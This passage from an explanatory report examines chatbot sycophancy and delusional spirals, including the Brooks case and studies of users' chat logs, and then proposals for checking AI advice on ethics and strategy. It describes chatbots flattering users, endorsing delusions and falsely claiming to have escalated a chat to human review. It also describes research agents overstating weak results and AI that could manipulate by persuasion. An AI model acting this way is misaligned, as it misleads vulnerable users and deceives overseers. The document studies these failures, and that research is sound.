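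Gemini judged from a description how often such claims are true, without finding an error in the mathematics, and it would probably have dismissed an amateur's real discovery just as readily. In May 2025 a stranger's claim that a chatbot had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have sounded equally unlikely, yet Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, with a proof that anyone could run through a checker. A very low starting probability is a reason to demand a test as strong as a proof checker. If one such claim in 10,000 is true, passing a check with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises the chance to only about 0.2%.

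Brooks really applied only one of the four indirect checks, cross-model agreement, and it worked once he asked a neutral question. He had no forecasts that could have failed, so he never tested predictive success. For downstream verification, he relied on ChatGPT's reports about itself. His repeated questions didn't test paraphrase consistency, because each answer could build on the previous ones.

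ChatGPT continued to invent things after it admitted the error. It told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher who had spent four years at the company, knew ChatGPT couldn't do this. He still found the messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability, and it had not.

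Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks is now suing OpenAI and works for the Human Line Project, which supports people with similar experiences.

### Chat logs from 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, looked for patterns in logs collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and where the model is known, most were exchanged with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 cases involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant died by suicide.

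The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. An AI model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code. A message matched a code if it scored at least 7 or 9, depending on the code. One code, "grand significance", covers messages that call the user or their ideas momentous. The lead researcher, Jared Moore, gave "you're Einstein" as an example in Dupré (2026), *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

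| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged over participants |
|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% |
| Called the user or their ideas momentous | 37.5% |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% |
| Dismissed evidence against the user's view | 2.7% |

The figure for momentous ideas is probably too high. To check the AI's coding, three people judged whether each of 20 messages fit this code. The AI had flagged 13 of them, but a majority of the raters agreed on only four of those, and never unanimously. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true rate would be nearer 12%. Thirteen messages are too few to correct the figure confidently, and the raters' disagreements show that people don't share a clear standard for grandiose praise. Coding was more reliable for some other behaviours, such as a chatbot's claims to be sentient.

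Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same people's logs to estimate who influenced whom. Their model uses earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a more lasting effect and were the largest influence overall, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. This fits Brooks's experience of asking for a second opinion within the same conversation. However, the estimates rely on the order of messages, so a topic that both sides kept returning to could produce some of the same pattern.

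A person doesn't have to reason badly to be misled in this way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability but didn't know that the chatbot tended to agree with them. Some became at least 99% confident in a falsehood, and this happened more often when the chatbot was more sycophantic. For example, a user might start at even odds and treat each encouraging reply as twice as likely if the idea is good as if it is bad. After seven such replies, the odds are 128 to 1, or over 99%. If the chatbot would have encouraged the user either way, the replies were not evidence, and the user's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

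Moore and colleagues chose participants because something had gone wrong, and left out logs without signs of delusion. Their percentages therefore describe harmful conversations and don't measure how often an ordinary user ends up in one. The study also has no comparison group of people whose unusual ideas turned out to be right, and chatbots may have praised those ideas just as lavishly.

### A method for predicting the stock market

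*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and later turned to it for personal advice. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily but received some treatment against his will. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full time.

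Unlike chronoarithmics, a method for predicting share prices can be tested without an expert, by writing down a month of forecasts and comparing them with the market. But it would be unfair to expect this of someone in a manic episode, and it might not have helped, because psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that don't change in the face of conflicting evidence. The checks in this report assume a reader who is well enough to act on a bad result, or who has someone nearby who can.

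Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. One case can't rule out that the illness would have developed anyway, since mania often first appears in early adulthood. Heavy late-night chatbot use could be an early symptom as well as a cause.

### Hoaxes that passed expert review

Trained reviewers have also accepted empty work. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in the cultural studies journal *Social Text* arguing that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. He had filled it with deliberate nonsense about physics and mathematics, and soon announced that it was a hoax. The editors knew cultural studies but not physics, and did not send the article to a physicist. They later said they had found it odd but welcomed a scientist's interest in their subject. Because Sokal was a physicist, they seem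 to have read his obscure passages with some of the charity that Sperber's gurus receive.

In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles random computer science papers with graphs and references. They submitted two of its papers to a conference, which accepted one without reviewing it. By 2014 the computer scientist Cyril Labbé had found more than 120 generated papers in conference proceedings published by Springer and IEEE. Both publishers then withdrew the papers.

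Any computer scientist who read a SCIgen paper carefully would have seen that it was meaningless. Its acceptance suggests that nobody did, so the label "peer reviewed" was about as weak as evidence as ChatGPT's report of a successful simulation. Sokal's case is closer to that of Brooks's friends, because intelligent people read the text but lacked the knowledge to judge its central claims. These hoaxes show that a reader relying on expert approval should find out whether an expert in the relevant subject examined the work. They can't establish how often review fails, because people rarely hear about the fakes that reviewers rejected.

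### What developers have changed

Automated tools could have detected the problem in Brooks's conversation. Milton reports that Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on a section of more than 200 messages. The tools classified 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In October it updated GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, to avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71–77%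 of the time across the sensitive topics they rated. OpenAI later gave its models summaries of safety-relevant context. The gains it reported for GPT-5.5 Instant concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not false discoveries. Anthropic has said it is working on having Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about grandiose thinking.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025, that would be about 490,000 people. Many of these people would have been ill anyway, and some of the flags are false alarms, so the figure doesn't measure harm from chatbots. It also leaves out mentally well people who believe in an empty theory.

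Independent tests also show improvement. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people and had an AI judge code each reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 50.3% of replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o called the user or their ideas momentous in 45.1% of replies, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

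The fair comparison is between models given the same excerpts. The original replies showed delusional behaviours 86.2% of the time, but the researchers had picked those excerpts because they contained such behaviour, so even GPT-4o scored much better when they ran it again. GPT-5.1 judged the replies and might have scored a closely related model such as GPT-5.4 too favourably, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

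Long conversations remain a weakness. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours rose by about 4 percentage points with 100 earlier messages added, and Brooks exchanged thousands of messages. Better models can also sound profound even when they repeat themselves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one person rating GPT-5's replies in ChatGPT noticed only on a close second reading that the elaborate language kept repeating the same content.

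A model that never calls an idea momentous would get a perfect score on that part of *DelusionEval*, but its doubts would be useless to someone with a real discovery. To measure whether a model's praise has become better evidence that an idea is good, researchers would have to add conversations about unusual ideas that later proved correct and count how often the model recognises them.

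## Arguments about advice that no outcome can settle

Some ideas can't be proved right or wrong by observation. Suppose a water authority could cut its costs by pumping from an aquifer, a body of underground water, that would take thousands of years to refill. An AI advises against it because the people who need the water in 200 years will matter as much as people do today. If a person's interests counted for 1% less with each year of delay, a shortage in 200 years would carry only 13% of the weight of one today (0.99²⁰⁰), and the savings might outweigh it. Engineers can measure how fast the water level falls, but not whether 1% or 0% is the right figure.

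Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question *conceptual* if people can make progress on it by weighing arguments but can neither realistically obtain the true answer nor agree on a method for finding it. Most of philosophy fits this description. Long-range strategy fits less well, because a plan for the next century includes predictions that will eventually prove true or false. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that researchers can grade similar forecasts that cover shorter periods or were made long ago. Ethical claims never get such feedback, and although people may come to agree on an ethical question, they could all be wrong.

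### A well-meaning adviser that is persuasive and wrong

An obvious way to make an AI better at philosophy is to have it write arguments and ask professional philosophers to grade them. Training then reinforces whatever the philosophers find convincing. The AI could become more persuasive than any human philosopher and lead people into a serious moral mistake, even if it were only trying to help. Wen and colleagues could detect this kind of effect because their questions had known answers, but in ethics we have no such answers to check against.

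Expert reviewers already approve arguments for false conclusions. Utilitarians think the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing overall, while Kantians think some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Reviewers approve arguments for both theories, but the theories contradict each other, so at least one is false. If reviewers approved arguments for five incompatible theories equally often, at least four in five of the approved arguments would support a false theory.

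*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that such AI would also weaken beliefs that people reach through ordinary argument. Philosophers say that a discovery *undercuts* a belief if it removes the reason for the belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who thinks a wall is red has less reason to think so after noticing a red lamp shining on it. A reader who can't fault an argument normally has some reason to accept its conclusion. But if an AI can write such an argument for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so the argument is very weak evidence. This conclusion depends on AI's persuasiveness outpacing its accuracy, which the article describes as plausible given how developers train AI.

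Developers could use debates about questions with known answers to train a second AI to recognise manipulative arguments. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, doubts that this would work for philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no other established method for answering. Nobody has a list of philosophical claims that are certainly true or false, and people don't agree on which philosophical arguments are manipulative. A detector trained on history and physics might therefore miss a trick that works only in ethics. It could still catch tricks that work in any subject, such as changing the meaning of a word mid-argument.

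Even defining manipulation is a philosophical problem. Carlsmith notes that brainwashing clearly counts, but that emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. An AI may also be able to predict that a user will agree to a choice explained one way and refuse the same choice explained another way. Asking the user which explanation is fairer doesn't solve the problem, because the answer may also depend on how the AI phrases that question.

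### Grading the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues tested whether people can judge philosophical arguments more reliably than conclusions. They collected 442 texts that defend a position on subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind, and 951 critiques of those texts. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people scored critiques from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity and correctness, and gave each an overall rating. One person rated nearly all the critiques.

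One text presents a moral conclusion as following from two factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique locates the hidden moral claim in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 and praised it for identifying the "ought" in the first premise.

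To measure agreement, four raters scored the same 52 critiques and two others scored some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by a mean of 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 after it. For GPT-5, the best model in the study, the difference was 0.17. That comparison favours the raters because their own scores are part of the average. But when Cooper and colleagues compared two experts' separate ratings of 209 critiques, the experts were still closer to each other (0.14) than GPT-5 was to one of them (0.21).

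In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This is encouraging, because a reader may be able to recognize a bad argument without knowing the answer to the question. However, there were few raters, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have agreed less. The raters also still had three large disagreements, including one over how convincing an appeal to intuition was.

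Some AI-written critiques made a correct point but showed in the next few sentences that the model hadn't understood it. The raters disagreed about how much credit to give for being right by accident. A reader who doubts an AI's philosophical argument can check for the same lack of understanding by asking the AI to apply its main point to a new example.

### Choosing an adviser by its record on other questions

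In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that AI could bring advanced knowledge to subjects that people now treat as matters of judgement, such as philosophy and foreign affairs. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan of Shulman's for doing this.

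Developers first train several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning, which Bentham's Bulldog calls epistemic constitutions. One AI might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another prefers simple general principles. The AIs then compete on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can check the answers. Finally, people ask the winners the questions whose answers nobody can check, and trust what they say.

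The plan works only if skill carries over. Suppose developers train 100 AIs and choose the one with the best record. If skill follows a bell curve, the winner will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on checkable questions, and

expected lead on uncheckable questions = r × 2.5

where r is the correlation between the two skills across the AIs.

| Correlation (r) | Expected lead, in standard deviations | Chance of beating a randomly chosen AI on uncheckable questions |
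|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Training more AIs hardly helps if r, the correlation between skill on checkable questions and skill on the rest, is low. The best of 1,000 AIs would lead the average by about 3.2 standard deviations on checkable questions, but if r is 0.2, its expected lead on the rest is only 0.65. To measure r for ethics, researchers would need to know which ethical answers are right, and then they wouldn't need to pick an AI this way.

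Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for questions that can't be checked. In science, good reasoning may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data. In ethics, it may depend on starting from the right intuitions, which the competition might not test at all. Two AIs could tie in the competition by making identical forecasts and proving the same theorems, even if one counts a pig's pain as equal to a person's and the other ignores it.

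The essay replies that an AI might have better starting intuitions than people. For example, people tend to neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't. Better intuitions could correct some errors about how many people the aquifer would supply, but they wouldn't show how much each person should count. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if this plan failed, it would be hard to see how any other method could assure people of the right answers. This may be a good reason to try the plan, but it isn't evidence that the plan's answers would be true.

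People could at least test the plan on philosophical questions where they are already confident, such as whether cruelty for fun is wrong. This would eliminate some bad candidates, but also any AI that had discovered a real mistake in those beliefs. Many people were once confident that slavery was acceptable.

### Evidence on whether skill carries over

In the study of philosophical critiques, models with more general ability were usually better at ranking critiques of the same text. GPT-5's error score was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. But training models to reason at length before answering, which has greatly improved their mathematics and programming, made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly better with extended reasoning (0.086 against 0.090) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse (0.112 against 0.098). Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this reasoning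 mainly on problems with checkable answers and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual ones.

If they are right, some ways of improving on checkable questions are much less useful than others for Shulman's plan. The evidence for general ability is also weaker than it looks, because the strongest critiques often came from the researchers themselves and the weakest from AI, so a model could do well just by telling the researchers' writing style from the AI's.

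In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study that all three helped to write. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of an unpublished AI research paper and had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

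The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the original authors', then abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

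The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Two projects and one repeat are good evidence of a gap for the models tested, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Open-ended research also differs from ethics, because later experiments can show that a research finding is wrong. The failures are still relevant to advice on ethics and strategy, where an adviser also has to judge whether its reasons are strong enough to support its conclusion and when to start again.

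Optimists cite human reasoning as an example of a skill that carries over to questions it wasn't selected for. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, not for philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people nevertheless know many things they can't verify directly, such as that stars continue to exist after they move beyond the visible universe. A general ability to reason, developed for other purposes, seems to have been enough for people to learn these things.

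The example of the stars is less like ethics than it appears, because physicists have tested the theories that imply it. By contrast, the way people's values evolved may even be a reason to doubt them, and Dale and Saad (2024) discuss arguments for this in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. If a species that reproduced differently would have found different things obviously right, then finding something obviously right is weaker evidence that it is. An AI that learned its intuitions from human writing would have the same problem.

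### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog describes another plan, in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the AIs agree with them. Developers use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on.

The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher whose work many people can recognise as excellent though they couldn't have produced it. Carlsmith also thinks developers should take advantage of the difference between producing and evaluating philosophy. But admiration for Parfit doesn't clearly show that people have this ability, because most readers already know that other philosophers admire him.

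The AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study provide a little evidence for the assumption. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats, so for these systems finding faults was easier than doing better work.

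A grader on the ladder has the harder job of recognising work above its own level, including good ideas that look like mistakes. Go professionals failed to do this when they first saw AlphaGo's move 37. The result of the game gave them a reason to reconsider the move, but a philosophical argument has no such result. Even in AI research, experts often disagree about quality. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

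Mistakes could also build up. Suppose each generation has a 3% chance of adopting an error that its graders can't detect. After 30 generations, the chance of at least one such error is about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). A later, more capable generation might find the error, unless its training had taught it to treat the error as good reasoning. The Claude model that praised the mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument would have passed on that kind of error.

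Bentham's Bulldog raises two further doubts. At some level, recognising good philosophy may stop being easier than producing it. The ideal utilitarian may also reason no better than the ideal Kantian, in which case better reasoning would never lead them to agree. The essay answers that it would be surprising if the ability to recognise good work suddenly disappeared, and that enough skill in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists also had fossils and breeding experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that skill in reasoning alone would be enough.

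Researchers could try the ladder on questions whose answers are hidden from the graders. Beginners in mathematics could grade slightly better students on their reasoning alone, those students could grade the next group, and so on up to experts. Each group would have to work without textbooks and proof checkers, because philosophers can't use them to settle ethics. If the graders kept choosing people who turned out to be right, the method would deserve more trust.

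### When different systems reach the same answer

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs by different methods and trusting them where they agree. If they agree that lying is usually wrong but disagree about the aquifer, people would rely on them only about lying. This is a sensible response to disagreement, but as with factual questions, agreement is weaker evidence if the AIs were trained on the same books. In the ladder plan, the same philosophers may also have graded them.

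AIs trained on modern writing would nearly all condemn slavery. If developers trained several AIs only on books from a society that accepted slavery, those AIs might agree just as strongly that it was permissible. Agreement would be more impressive if AIs trained on the writing of different centuries and cultures began with opposite views and converged after examining the arguments. Even then, researchers would have to make sure that the AIs hadn't all been rewarded during training for the same kinds of argument.

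Combining the plans makes this harder, because a competition on mathematics and forecasting keeps AIs that reason in similar ways and removes the others. The winners' agreement is therefore less informative than agreement among all the original candidates. Developers could ask every AI the ethical questions before the competition, then check whether the winners agree more than the same number of candidates chosen at random. If they do, success on checkable questions is at least connected with a particular ethical view, though the reason may have nothing to do with whether that view is true.

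### If ethics has no single right answer

Carlsmith thinks that parts of philosophy, especially ethics, may lack the correct answers that the arguments so far have assumed. For example, people can extend their existing moral ideas in several ways to decide whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, and perhaps none of these ways is objectively correct. People may still want to extend their ideas in a way they would accept after careful thought. Carlsmith calls this *human-like philosophy* and notes that different people might accept different results.

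An ethical insight would then be a discovery about people. The AI would be right about the aquifer if the citizens would agree with its advice after learning the facts and thinking about them long enough. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this would make ethics easier for an AI, because people can check what someone would value under particular conditions. The authority could give a random sample of residents a month to study the aquifer, then see what they decide.

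But the result might depend on how the AI explains the choice. If one group of residents hears first about their great-great-grandchildren and another about this year's water bills, the groups may reach different conclusions, and somebody has to decide which explanation was fair. The authority could at least try both explanations. If the groups agree after a month, the order of the facts probably didn't determine their answer.

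Carlsmith expects a sufficiently advanced AI to know how people would extend their ideas, but is more worried about whether it will reason that way when it gives advice. A good record on mathematics and forecasts is weak evidence that it will, because an AI could be excellent at both and still answer ethical questions by a standard its users would reject.

Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks that even if AIs fell short, they would probably come closer than people do. These are one writer's judgements, and there is no record of similar predictions to test them against. They also concern future systems, since the essay rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students.

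Carlsmith points out that people make philosophical mistakes all the time and usually recover from them. The mistakes become catastrophic mainly when they put people permanently on the wrong path. If the water authority leaves the aquifer alone, it can still decide to empty it in ten years, but an emptied aquifer can't be refilled for thousands of years. That is a reason to wait if the arguments are close. But some households may struggle to pay for more expensive water in the meantime, and the authority has to decide how much that matters, even though no outcome can show whether it was right.
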